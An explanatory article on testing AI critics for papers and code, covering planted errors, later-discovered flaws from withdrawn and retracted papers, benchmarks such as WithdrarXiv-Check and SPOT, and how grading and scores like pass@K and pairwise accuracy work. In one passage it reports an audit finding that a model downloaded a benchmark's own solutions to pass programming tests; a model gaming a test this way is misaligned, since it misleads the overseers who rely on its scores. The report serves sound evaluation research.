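# Testing AI critics on flaws that were discovered only later

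## Why critics are tested on flaws that were found later

An AI critic is a model asked to find flaws in a piece of work, such as a scientific paper, a mathematical proof or a computer program. Nearly all of today's critics are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They write a list of objections or something close to a referee's report. Each flaw that a critic reports is called a flag. A flag can be wrong, and the person who receives it often cannot tell whether it is without redoing much of the work.

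People want AI critics because AI has made papers easy to produce, while checking them still takes expert time. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. The organisers also added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this the largest deployment to date, and report from their own experiments that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim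 Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

An editor who relies on a critic needs to know how good it is. A critic that misses most errors gives the editor false confidence, and one that objects to everything takes more time than it saves. Wrong objections can be as fluent as right ones, so a tester can't judge a critic from its reviews alone and needs an independent record of the work's flaws.

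### Ground truth, recall and precision

That record of right answers is the ground truth for measuring a critic's recall and precision. Recall is the share of recorded flaws that the critic reports, and precision is the share of the critic's flags that are correct.

Suppose the record lists five flaws in a paper. A critic raises eight flags, and three of them each describe a different recorded flaw. Recall is 3/5, or 60%. The *measured* precision, which counts only flags that match the record, is 3/8, or 37.5%. This equals the true precision only if the other five flags are all wrong. If two of them describe real flaws missing from the record, the true precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, but a tester who has only the record cannot tell whether this is the case.

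A critic can score well on recall or precision alone without being useful. If it objects to everything, its recall approaches 100%, and if it raises a single obvious flag per paper, its precision may be perfect. The first behaviour does occur. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. The most lenient did so for 17.5% of the articles and the harshest for all of them. Some of those articles may well deserve it, but a model that gives every article the same verdict doesn't help an editor find out which.

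### Planting flaws on purpose

The quickest way to get ground truth is to insert an error, called a planted flaw, into a finished piece of work. The tester records the error and checks whether the critic reports it. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) inserts logical contradictions into conference papers because planting yields "unambiguous evaluation targets". The tester can then measure recall by counting how many of the planted flaws the critic reports.

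Medical editors used this method on human reviewers long before anyone used it on models. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues published an experiment with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They took three reports of randomised controlled trials (studies that assign patients to treatments by chance), removed the authors' names, and inserted errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the journal asked 607 reviewers to take part. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, each report contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each report. On average they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. The standard deviation around the lower average was 1.9, so a fair number of reviewers must have found one major error or none.

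In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted an extension of this experiment on the medical preprint server medRxiv. The team gave the old manuscripts to 15 language models. The human reviewers had found 27% of the inserted errors. The models found between 53% and 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found the most, the Polish outlet Geekweek reported in *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

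A model might have done well on the 2008 manuscripts because its training data included discussions of them. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1, explains that the team reduced this risk by building a second set from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 reached 99% on the newer papers, so memory of the particular manuscripts is unlikely to explain the result. Familiarity with the types of error is harder to rule out, because they stayed the same and may have appeared in discussions of the original experiment. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without information about who had written them. A grader could favour the phrasing of a closely related model, but a fixed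 key leaves little room for that, and such a bias could hardly account for a gap between 27% and 96%.

Hamroun's results from the same month barely overlap with these, though both teams used the same basic method on current models. Besides the intact articles, Hamroun gave the four models versions with one planted flaw each, a methodological or statistical error specific to the article's field. The models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Part of the gap may come from the choice of models, since two of Hamroun's four were open-weight (anyone can download them). The type of flaw probably matters more. Errors such as botched randomisation are standard failings of clinical trials and are covered in every guide to reviewing them, while there is no such checklist for a field-specific error in a cell biology paper.

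### Machine-made errors and missing sentences

Inserting errors by hand is slow, so Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated it in *FLAWS*. They started with papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, and used only accepted papers because these were less likely to contain serious mistakes of their own. A critic that reported such a mistake but missed the planted one would lose the point. The papers also had to be recent so that the critics were unlikely to have seen them in training.

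Language models then rewrote passages in each paper to invalidate one of its central claims, and a filter discarded trivial edits. This left 713 pairs of a paper and an error, with 448 of the errors written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 by OpenAI's GPT 5. The critic returned a ranked list of passages that might contain the error, and it scored a hit if the right passage was among the first *k*. GPT 5 had the highest hit rate of the five models at *k* = 3, with 19.2%, and it reached 39.1% at *k* = 10.

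Those models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are of historical interest. The scoring rule is still useful because it limits how many guesses a critic gets. A critic with ten guesses has double the hit rate of the same critic with three, but a person has to read seven more passages. A recall figure reported without the number of flags leaves out this extra reading.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types that ranged from statistical slips to unjustified claims about cause and effect. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors and made 512 comments across the ten papers. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool named Reviewer3, caught 30 and made 125 comments. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more.

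GPT-5.5 made several hundred comments that matched no planted error. Some of them may have identified real flaws, since psychology papers have flaws of their own and nobody had checked the original papers for them. Counting all these comments as false alarms would put measured precision at about 14%, so that figure would mean very little. Litvak claims only to have measured recall. Measuring precision would require experts to check every comment by hand.

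Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from differences between systems rather than extra attempts. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion, along with the disclosures about preregistration (filing a public plan before collecting data). Without those sentences, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and kept the ones that worked, so a careful referee would ask about the missing information.

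Litvak also explains how the errors became this hard to catch. The first batch was too basic, and the models caught nearly everything. Over several rounds of revision, deleting text turned out to be the way to make errors subtle. This is a sensible way to compare systems, since a test that every system passes can't rank them, but it means the tester sets the difficulty. The figure of 71 therefore supports a rough ranking of critics, though Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors. It doesn't predict what share of mistakes GPT-5.5 would catch in a new psychology paper.

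The wording of the prompt can also change a critic's score. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah put deliberate errors into 13 papers. Models such as GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to "review the paper", and did better when told to look for errors.

### Two limits of planting

A benchmark built from planted flaws can test critics only on mistakes that its makers already know how to describe. In *SciReview*, a benchmark of scientific reviewing, for example, an expert in the field inserts a small set of "natural errors" into a research text and writes the explanations that serve as the answer key.

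Planted flaws can still be very hard to find. Litvak understood all seven omissions, but no system found them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the errors in FLAWS and then came last of the five models at locating errors with ten guesses, at 19.8%, so making a mistake and noticing one are evidently different skills. However, a planted set cannot contain a mistake that nobody involved has thought of, and people would most want a critic's help with that kind of mistake.

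The other limit is that planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Litvak notes that individual errors may be unlike anything a researcher would do by accident, or that each error may be realistic but the mix of categories wrong. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly over categories, but errors in real papers surely aren't, and nobody knows the true proportions. If the most common real errors are ones that models handle badly, a critic could score 71 on the benchmark and do much worse in actual use.

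Litvak sketches a way to correct for the mixture, which is to run the critics on ordinary papers, sort their findings by category, and divide each count by the rate at which they caught planted errors of that category. If critics catch only 10% of planted errors of some type and report five cases in a sample of real papers, the estimate is 5/0.10, or 50 cases. If no critic catches a type, the rate is zero and the estimate is undefined, so Litvak concedes that the scheme probably won't work yet. The scheme also assumes that critics catch real errors at the same rate as planted errors of the same type. That assumption is what is in doubt, and better critics would not resolve it.

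OpenAI made an early attempt to check this directly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a critic named CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and wrote the criticism that a good reviewer would have given. The team tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural bugs that people had noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary output. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. On the natural bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases.

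The critics thus kept an advantage over people on real bugs, which gives some support to tests that use planted ones. It is hard to tell how much of the advantage remained, because the comparison measured which critique was preferred, not what share of the bugs each one caught. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. And a human reviewer had already spotted the natural bugs, so they could not show how well a critic finds bugs that human reviewers miss. The same work came closer to testing this when the critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

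### Letting later events supply the answers

Errors in work that has already passed inspection matter most to anyone who hopes to use a critic as more than a faster referee. A tester cannot plant such errors, but can wait for others to find them or, better, use older work in which they have already been found. Suppose a paper passes peer review in 2015. In 2021 a reader finds that one step of the main proof fails and writes to the authors, who agree and withdraw the paper. The tester gives a critic the 2015 version, asks what is wrong with it, and uses the reader's finding as the answer key. That finding is an example of delayed ground truth, which did not exist when the work appeared and was supplied by later events.

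Nobody designed that flaw for a test, so there is no doubt that it is realistic. The authors and referees also missed it, although they had every reason to look. A critic that finds it from the 2015 text alone has done something they failed to do. The tester only needs to understand the flaw once someone else has explained it, which is usually far easier than finding it, so the first limit of planting is much less restrictive.

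Flaws found later provide a messier answer key than planted ones. Xi and colleagues chose planting partly because authors who withdraw a paper often do not specify the exact error, and because critical comments on published papers can themselves rest on misreadings. Cleaning such records by hand is slow. SPOT, a benchmark of real errors in published and withdrawn papers, contains 91 errors from 83 papers, while FLAWS produced 713 automatically. The record also over-represents flaws that were easy to find.

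Even after a long wait, a flaw enters the record only if someone can verify it, by redoing the calculation, running the code or repeating the study. The reader in 2021 may have needed six years and some luck to find the bad step, but once it was found, the authors could see that it failed. A mistake that no one could recognise even when shown it would still be missing from the answer key, however long the tester waited.

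## How a later correction becomes a test item and a score

Suppose that in March 2023 three computer scientists post a preprint (a paper put online before peer review) about networks of nodes joined by links. They call a link or a node critical if removing it splits the network. Their main result, Theorem 1, depends on Lemma 4, which states that a network without a critical link has no critical node. The lemma is false. Two triangles that share one corner stay connected if any single link is removed, but removing the shared corner separates them.

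A reader notices this in January 2026 and writes to the authors. In February the reader posts the counterexample on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. In March, three years after the release, the authors withdraw the preprint and explain that Lemma 4 is false.

This preprint is invented, but testers do turn real corrections into test items. They recover the flawed version, remove every trace of the correction, write down the flaw, check that a reader could have spotted it, and add a control. Then they run the critic and grade the problems it flags.

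### Building the item

Testers look for corrections where people announce them, but most announcements are unusable. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) started from 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a large preprint server, because of critical errors. Many of the withdrawal comments mentioned only "some mistakes", which gives a grader nothing to compare a critic's flag with. A language model judged that 2,190 comments clearly specified the error, and manual checks reduced these to 1,225, which became the WithdrarXiv-Check dataset.

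Papers that stay online after a correction are another source. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, searched the notes that mathematicians attach to new versions of their preprints. They kept notes that contained a word such as "error" or "flaw" along with "lemma", "theorem" or "proposition", had a language model discard those about typos, and checked the rest by hand.

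The tester then needs the work as it stood before the correction. arXiv keeps earlier versions of papers, so the 2023 preprint is still available. For software, the project's version history contains the code from before a fix.

Testers remove traces of the later correction by deleting any withdrawal notice and preventing the critic from looking up the answer. Zhang and Abernethy gave their critics no web search because the withdrawal comments are online. Teo and colleagues switched off literature search for the same reason when they reused WithdrarXiv-Check in *Beyond Imitation*. For a smaller benchmark of AI-written proofs with referee reports, Barkallah and colleagues left search on but blocked websites that might hold the reports and checked which sites the critics visited.

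These precautions are needed because models sometimes look up the answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes an audit of 500 programming attempts that had passed their tests. In four of them, the model had downloaded the benchmark's own solution from its public repository. A tester can block a website but can't delete what a model learned in training, so the item's dates also matter.

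The record of the flaw should state where it is and what is wrong. For the invented preprint it might read: "Lemma 4, page 7. The lemma claims that a network without a critical link has no critical node. Two triangles sharing a corner are a counterexample." Real records often contain less. Barkallah and colleagues record only the location, and one of their entries is based on the note "Minor corrections to Theorem 1.5 and Lemma 2.1", which doesn't explain what was wrong. The SPOT benchmark, introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), also includes a description of each error, the authors' acknowledgement copied word for word, and the error's category and severity.

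The tester also has to decide what counts as one flaw. Theorem 1 fails because Lemma 4 does, so separate entries for them would count the same mistake twice in a critic's score. MathErrataBench, a benchmark in *K2-Horizon* with 717 recorded issues in 200 mathematics preprints, has one entry per "root mathematical defect". It leaves out typos, but a one-symbol correction counts as a typo only if a reader could infer it from the text without repairing an argument. For software, *MetaVul* (2026) treats the lines that the fix changed or deleted as the flawed ones, or the surrounding lines if the fix only added code.

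The next step is to check that the flaw is visible in the material the critic will receive. Lemma 4 passes because its statement is enough to find the counterexample, but a paper withdrawn because of a faulty instrument would fail. Zhang and Abernethy excluded errors in cited references, bugs in unpublished code, unreliable raw data and problems that only new observations revealed. Without experts in each field, they could not be sure of catching every such case, and if any remain, no critic can get a perfect score.

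Son and colleagues repeated the check after converting their papers from PDF to text and images. In pilot runs the conversion had garbled formulas, and models had reported the garbling as errors.

The last part of the item is the control, ideally a repaired version of the same work. Suppose that in May 2026 the authors post a new version restricted to networks in which no node has more than three links. Lemma 4 is true for these networks, because a critical node with at most three links must be connected to at least one of the pieces it holds together by a single link, and that link is critical too. The new version needs the same cleaning as the old one, because a sentence thanking the reader who found the mistake would reveal which version is the control.

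A repair can be faulty. *Vul-RAG* (2024), which pairs vulnerable code with its patched version, warns that the patched code needs its own check. Many withdrawn papers have no repaired version. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) pairs each paper withdrawn because its results were already known with two substitutes, which are papers from the same category that were published within a year of it and not withdrawn. This is a weaker control because the substitutes differ from the flawed paper in many other ways and may contain undiscovered flaws.

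### The dates that every item carries

Each item has six dates, and we can use the intervals between them to answer different questions. For the invented preprint, the dates are its release (March 2023), the discovery of the flaw (January 2026), its disclosure on PubPeer (February 2026), its confirmation by the authors (March 2026), the critic's training cutoff (say, December 2025) and the test (October 2026).

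| Interval | In the example | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|
| Release to discovery | 34 months | The discovery delay, a rough sign of how hard the flaw was to notice |
| Training cutoff to disclosure | 2 months | Whether the critic could have learned the answer in training |
| Disclosure to confirmation | 1 month | How long the flaw was public but only alleged |
| Disclosure to test | 8 months | Whether a critic with web search could look the answer up |
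| Release to test | 43 months | How long people have had to find the work's other flaws |

The test can measure more than memory only if the flaw was disclosed after the model's training cutoff. The paper itself can have been released earlier. If a model was trained on the preprint in 2024, its training data included the false lemma but nothing pointing out that the lemma is false.

Some testers use the release date anyway, because it is safer and easier to look up. Son and colleagues kept only papers from 2024 onwards to avoid the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This filter and the removal of errors that required outside material cut their pool from 27,233 candidates to 273. The date filter also meant that, when they published the benchmark in May 2025, none of its errors can have gone unnoticed for much more than 16 months. A tester who wants flaws that went unnoticed for a decade has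 to accept old papers and rely on the disclosure date.

The discovery date is often missing, since authors rarely say when the problem was first noticed. The withdrawal date can stand in for it, but this makes the delay look longer than it was.

### Grading the flags

The critic now receives the 2023 version. In a typical instruction, Zhang and Abernethy ask for up to five of the most critical problems, each with a location and an explanation. Suppose the critic returns these five flags, in this order.

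| | Flag | Comparison with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The proof of Theorem 1 lacks rigour and rests on lemmas that need more justification." | Too vague. It would fit almost any paper. |
| 2 | "Lemma 4 is not convincingly established." | Right place, no reason given. |
| 3 | "Page 7 assumes that a network which survives the loss of any link survives the loss of any node. A bow-tie shape does not." | Correct, though it mentions neither Lemma 4 nor triangles. |
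| 4 | "Lemma 4 fails because its induction has no base case." | Right place, wrong reason. The base case is on page 7. |
| 5 | "Lemma 6 divides by zero if the network has only two nodes." | Not in the record, though it may be true. |

The grader, usually another language model, checks only whether each flag describes the recorded flaw. Judging whether the flag is true would be much harder. Flag 5 therefore lowers measured precision even if Lemma 6 does fail.

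A grader can make two kinds of error. The first is to accept a flag that is vague or only close to the known flaw, such as flag 1 or flag 4. In one case Zhang and Abernethy describe, a paper's authors had traced the flaw to equation 13, but the critic reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation elsewhere. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as grader, called it "extremely likely" that the two equations were the same. To prevent such errors, Zhang and Abernethy ask the grader whether the flag refers to "exactly the same problem" and tell it to answer no unless it is certain. They count a hit only if a second grader, OpenAI's o3, agrees.

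Strict instructions make the grader more likely to make the opposite error, rejecting a correct flag because its wording differs from the record. Flag 3 could be rejected this way. Teo and colleagues found a possible case in WithdrarXiv-Check. One paper's authors had withdrawn it because of "a flaw in Lemma 9". The critic objected that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established, particularly the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9", but the grader rejected the flag.

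Teo and colleagues considered this rule too strict and added a looser one that accepts a similar problem. Under the looser rule, the best system's score rose from 16.1% to 26.1%. The AgentReview system rose from 5.7% to 18.5% and overtook AI Reviewer, which rose from 9.0% to 13.7%.

It is doubtful whether the Lemma 9 flag deserved credit. It resembles flag 2, and the authors never explained what was wrong with the lemma, so no grader could know whether the critic had found the flaw or had only distrusted a complicated passage. A more detailed record of the flaw would help more here than a better grader.

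When the record is specific, testers can measure how often a grader rejects correct flags and how often it accepts wrong ones. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security judged 50 flags without seeing the grader's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the grader on 48. In the other two cases, the grader had rejected a correct flag. A check of every flag the grader accepted in the whole evaluation found one that it should have rejected.

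The grader that Teo and colleagues used for planted contradictions also tended to miss real matches. It correctly found no match in 99.9% of its decisions on unaltered papers, but recognised only 86.8% of the cases in which the critic had found the contradiction. With this grader, a critic that finds half the flaws would score about 43%.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test that needs no human graders. It pairs each critique with an error from a different item, so that every acceptance is a mistake. On two datasets of marked errors, the grader accepted 0 of 298 pairs and 3 of 300. A grader that accepts flag 1 would do badly on this test, because a vague complaint fits an error from another item about as well as the right one. The test is less useful for catching a grader that accepts flag 4, because an error from another item will seldom be in the place that flag names.

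### Hit rate at k and pass@K

The simplest score is the hit rate at *k*, familiar from FLAWS:

**hit rate at *k*** = (papers on which at least one of the first *k* flags matches a recorded flaw) ÷ (all papers)

On the invented preprint, a strict grader accepts only flag 3, so the critic scores a hit at *k* = 3 or 5 and a miss at *k* = 1 or 2. A grader that compares only locations also accepts flag 2, so the critic scores a hit at *k* = 2 as well.

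Language models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so testers often run a critic several times. The score pass@*K* is the share of recorded flaws that it finds in at least one of *K* runs:

**pass@*K*** = (recorded flaws that the critic reports in at least one of *K* runs) ÷ (all recorded flaws)

Lowercase *k* is the maximum number of flags allowed in one reading of the paper, and capital *K* is the number of readings. Son and colleagues ran each model eight times and averaged over random selections of *K* runs. For o3, the best model they tested in 2025, pass@1 was 18.4% and pass@4 was 37.8%. If every flaw had had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%. The shortfall suggests that o3 found some flaws repeatedly and never found others.

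Neither score penalizes wrong flags. Suppose the preprint has 20 numbered statements and the grader compares only locations. A critic that picks five statements at random and calls each "not convincingly established" has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of naming Lemma 4. Over four runs, the chance of naming it at least once is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If the tester sets no limit on the number of flags, the critic can name all 20 statements and score 100% on both measures without reading the paper.

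### Pairwise accuracy

The control exposes such a critic. Pairwise accuracy gives credit only if the critic treats the flawed and the repaired version differently:

**pairwise accuracy** = (pairs in which the critic flags the flawed version and passes the repaired one) ÷ (all pairs)

A critic should pass the repaired version of a paper if it doesn't report the recorded flaw again, because that version may still have other flaws. The critic that names all 20 statements reports Lemma 4 in both versions and scores zero. The critic that names five at random gets the pair right if it picks Lemma 4 in the original version but not in the repaired one, and the probability of that is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%.

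In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) calculate that a critic that flags at a fixed rate *p*, regardless of what it is shown, gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%. It gets equally many backwards, passing the flawed version and flagging the repaired one. They therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives every such critic a net score of zero.

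Pairwise scoring is common in tests on software, where the critic usually gives a single verdict on a short piece of code. A frequent alternative is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *AEGIS* (2026) illustrates a weakness of F1 with a test set of 435 vulnerable functions and their 435 patched versions. A critic that calls all 870 vulnerable has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, even though it raises a false alarm on every patched function.

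Real models come close to this. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 of them on 1,000 pairs. Of the seven they accessed through commercial services, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that is no longer current, had the highest F1, also 0.67. It flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got 11% right. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all gave the two versions the same verdict more often than chance would explain, so they were reacting mostly to the code that the versions share.

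The models' weaknesses may not fully explain the poor results. Some functions are dangerous only because of how the rest of the program calls them, and the critic could not see those calls. Also, nobody measured how well people do on these pairs.

A pair can also contain a clue that has nothing to do with the flaw. Fixes usually add code, and the patched function was the longer one in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. A rule that always picks the shorter version as flawed would be right that often without analyzing the code. A simple classifier based on word frequencies picked the flawed version in 73% of all pairs, but in only 64% of pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

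## Withdrawn, corrected and retracted papers

The invented preprint about networks received two public notices, a PubPeer comment and an arXiv withdrawal. Real papers can also receive an erratum or a retraction. These four kinds of notice come from different people and establish different things about a flaw, so a tester who treats them alike may penalize a critic for missing one that no reader could have seen.

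### What each notice establishes

An erratum is a correction that a journal publishes while leaving the paper in place. The authors admit a specific mistake, such as a wrong formula or a mislabelled figure, and usually give the correct version. Errata are convenient test items because they describe the flaw clearly and the correction can serve as a control. But many of the mistakes are small, since authors who believed a mistake had destroyed their main result would normally have to retract the paper.

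To withdraw a preprint from arXiv, the author replaces its newest version with a notice and a comment. The author decides how detailed the comment is. One author explained that an integral on page 7 converges, contrary to the paper's claim. Another wrote only "60F15", a code for a branch of probability theory. No referee checks these comments, so a withdrawal shows that the author no longer stands behind the paper and, at best, what the author thinks is wrong with it. arXiv's administrators also remove some papers, for instance because of copied text.

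A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. Papers are often retracted for reasons other than mistakes. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) counts the reasons given for 12,651 retracted papers, some of which had several. Only 27% of the notices cite errors or unreliable results, while 22% cite manipulated peer review or a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers), 17% duplicated or manipulated images, 11% plagiarism and 7% falsified or fabricated data. A critic can't detect invented data from the paper alone if the data are consistent, so a tester has to read the notice before using a retraction as ground truth.

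Publishers also differ in how readily they retract. The ten publishers in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) had between 354 and more than 11,000 retractions each, and typical delays ranged from weeks to years. So the lack of a retraction is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

Anyone can post a criticism on PubPeer, often anonymously, and a comment alone is only an allegation. The flaw is confirmed if the authors reply and concede the point, but for many comments they never do. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) classifies the concerns that PubPeer users raised about 6,491 papers in one area of biology. Only 2,617 papers had both comments and a retraction, so journals had not retracted most of the criticised papers. Some criticisms of the unretracted papers were presumably wrong, and in other cases the journal may not have acted yet.

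### WithdrarXiv, the source collection

Most tests on withdrawn papers are based on one collection, WithdrarXiv. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) built it with arXiv's help from all of the more than 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024. They used GPT-4 to sort the authors' withdrawal comments into ten categories and checked 1,620 of the labels by hand. The labels were almost perfect (F1 of 0.997) for the category relevant here, critical errors in a paper's facts or methods. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists a Claude Sonnet model as the source of the labels instead of GPT-4, so the F1 score may not apply exactly to the released version.

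Critical errors were the most common reason for withdrawal (6,018 cases, or about 40%). Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, and 2,843 had become part of another publication. Only 136 were withdrawn for plagiarism. The mix of reasons is very different for journal retractions. Withdrawn papers are better for testing critics because a much larger share of them contain an honest mistake.

Many of those mistakes are mathematical. When Rao and colleagues grouped the comments about critical errors by theme, they found errors in proofs, gaps in arguments, wrong calculations and misunderstood theory, as well as flawed experiments and misleading figures. Withdrawal rates in combinatorics and differential geometry were several times those in machine learning. One false lemma can invalidate a whole mathematics paper, while machine-learning researchers can often rerun an experiment and post a new version,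 so the higher rates need not mean that mathematicians make more mistakes.

The papers in WithdrarXiv are preprints, and some may never have reached a referee. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, quotes Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions at the University of Zagreb, as saying that peer review generally roots out factual and methodological errors. If he is right, a competent referee would have caught many of the errors in WithdrarXiv. A critic that finds such an error is useful, because the authors missed it, but it hasn't necessarily outdone a referee.

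### WithdrarXiv-Check

WithdrarXiv-Check contains the 1,225 papers whose authors clearly described a critical error that a reader could find in the paper. Zhang and Abernethy tested five models on a random sample of 245 and set the rest aside for training. About half of the sample is mathematics, 29% is physics and 15% is computer science. The papers date from 2007 to 2024 and have a median length of 14 pages, though one has 136.

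Each model read each paper once, as a PDF, and could raise up to five flags. The instructions were general and did not mention mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then graded every flag against the authors' comment. The table gives the share of papers on which each critic scored a hit.

| Critic | Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader | o3 as grader | Both graders agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 80.4% | 50.2% | 48.2% |
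| o4-mini | 72.7% | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.5% | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.1% | 12.2% | 11.0% |

The choice of grader changed o3's score by 30 points, more than the gap between o3 and any other critic except Claude. o3 had hits on 197 papers when Gemini graded it and 123 when it graded itself. Requiring both graders to agree lowered the count only to 118, because Gemini accepted almost every hit that o3 accepted, so adding Gemini as a second grader gave little protection.

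There is little sign that o3 favoured its own flags. It accepted hits on about 60% as many papers as Gemini did, whether the flags were its own or Gemini's. No expert in the papers' fields checked the matches, so the true hit rate is unknown. It is probably closer to 50% than to 80%, because Gemini sometimes assumed a connection between a flag and a comment that was in neither text.

The choice of grading model affected the ranking less than the scores. With every grader, o3 came first and Claude last, and only the order of the three models in between changed. Claude's low score was partly due to the file format. It reported no problem in 64.9% of the PDFs, but its combined hit rate rose from 11.0% to 24.1% when it received the papers' LaTeX source (the marked-up text from which authors produce the PDF). The o3 model improved only slightly, to 50.6%.

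Zhang and Abernethy also asked the two graders whether each flag was true, whether or not it matched the authors' comment. In an average paper, the graders agreed that 29.5% of o3's flags were true. When o3 graded alone, it accepted only 36.9% of its own flags, while Gemini accepted 55.0%. These figures don't measure precision, because they rest on the judgments of two models that can differ widely, with no record to check them against. Still, o3's rejection of most of its own flags is a reason not to accept them unchecked. The whole check cost about six cents per paper for o3.

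### A second test on the same papers

Teo and colleagues obtained much lower scores when they reused the test set in October 2026. They left out papers longer than 30 pages, which reduced the sample to 211, and used only o3 as grader. Of the four reviewing systems they tested, the best was their own, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and reads a paper three times before writing a review. It named the authors' error in 34 papers, or 16.1%. The looser rule they introduced because of cases like the Lemma 9 flag added 21 papers.

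o3 had scored 50.2% with the same grader a year earlier. The task probably explains part of the gap. Zhang and Abernethy asked for a list of critical errors, whereas Teo and colleagues asked for a conference-style review with strengths, weaknesses and a score, which gave the reviewer more to write about than errors. The model matters too, since an earlier Claude had also done poorly on these papers. Nobody has separated the two explanations by running o3 with the review instructions or Claude Sonnet 4 with the list instructions on the same papers.

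Some systems could not have found certain errors because they did not process the text that contained them. LLM-Review, which came last with 2.4%, reads only the first ten pages and truncates long text within those pages. The best system's hit rate was nearly 18% on papers of up to 20 pages and 9.5% on papers of 21 to 30 pages. The second rate is based on only four hits, so the difference is weak evidence that length makes errors harder to find.

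The same system also took the planted-contradiction test in *Beyond Imitation*, which allows a rare comparison between planted and real flaws. With one review per paper, it caught 28.3% of the planted contradictions and 60.8% of those that undermined a paper's main claims. Teo and colleagues suspect that the planted ones were easier to catch because they clashed with the surrounding text. Human raters audited 50 of them and judged that 34% didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences. The planted errors were also in machine-learning papers, for which the system was designed, while most of the real ones were in mathematics and physics. The drop from 28.3% on planted flaws to 16.1% on real ones therefore can't be attributed to planting alone, but it gives some support to the concern that tests with planted flaws overstate a critic's ability.

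### SPOT

SPOT covers a wider range of sciences, with 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields, ranging from mathematics to medicine. Son and colleagues took withdrawn preprints from WithdrarXiv and criticised papers from PubPeer. They kept a PubPeer comment only if the authors had acknowledged the mistake in a reply, and they also applied other filters. The remaining papers average about 13,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 18 images. The authors issued corrections for 59 of the errors and withdrew or retracted their papers over the other 32.

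Ten models read every paper eight times and had to list the errors that undermined its scientific validity, with a location for each. A listed error counted only if its location matched the record and GPT-4.1, as grader, confirmed that it was the same error.

o3 had the highest recall and precision, finding 21.1% of the errors on average with a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest recall, 10.1%, and a precision of 3.1%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick found 0.9% of the errors. o3's pass@1 score was 18.4%, although it should equal its average recall under the formula for pass@1, so Son and colleagues presumably averaged the two differently.

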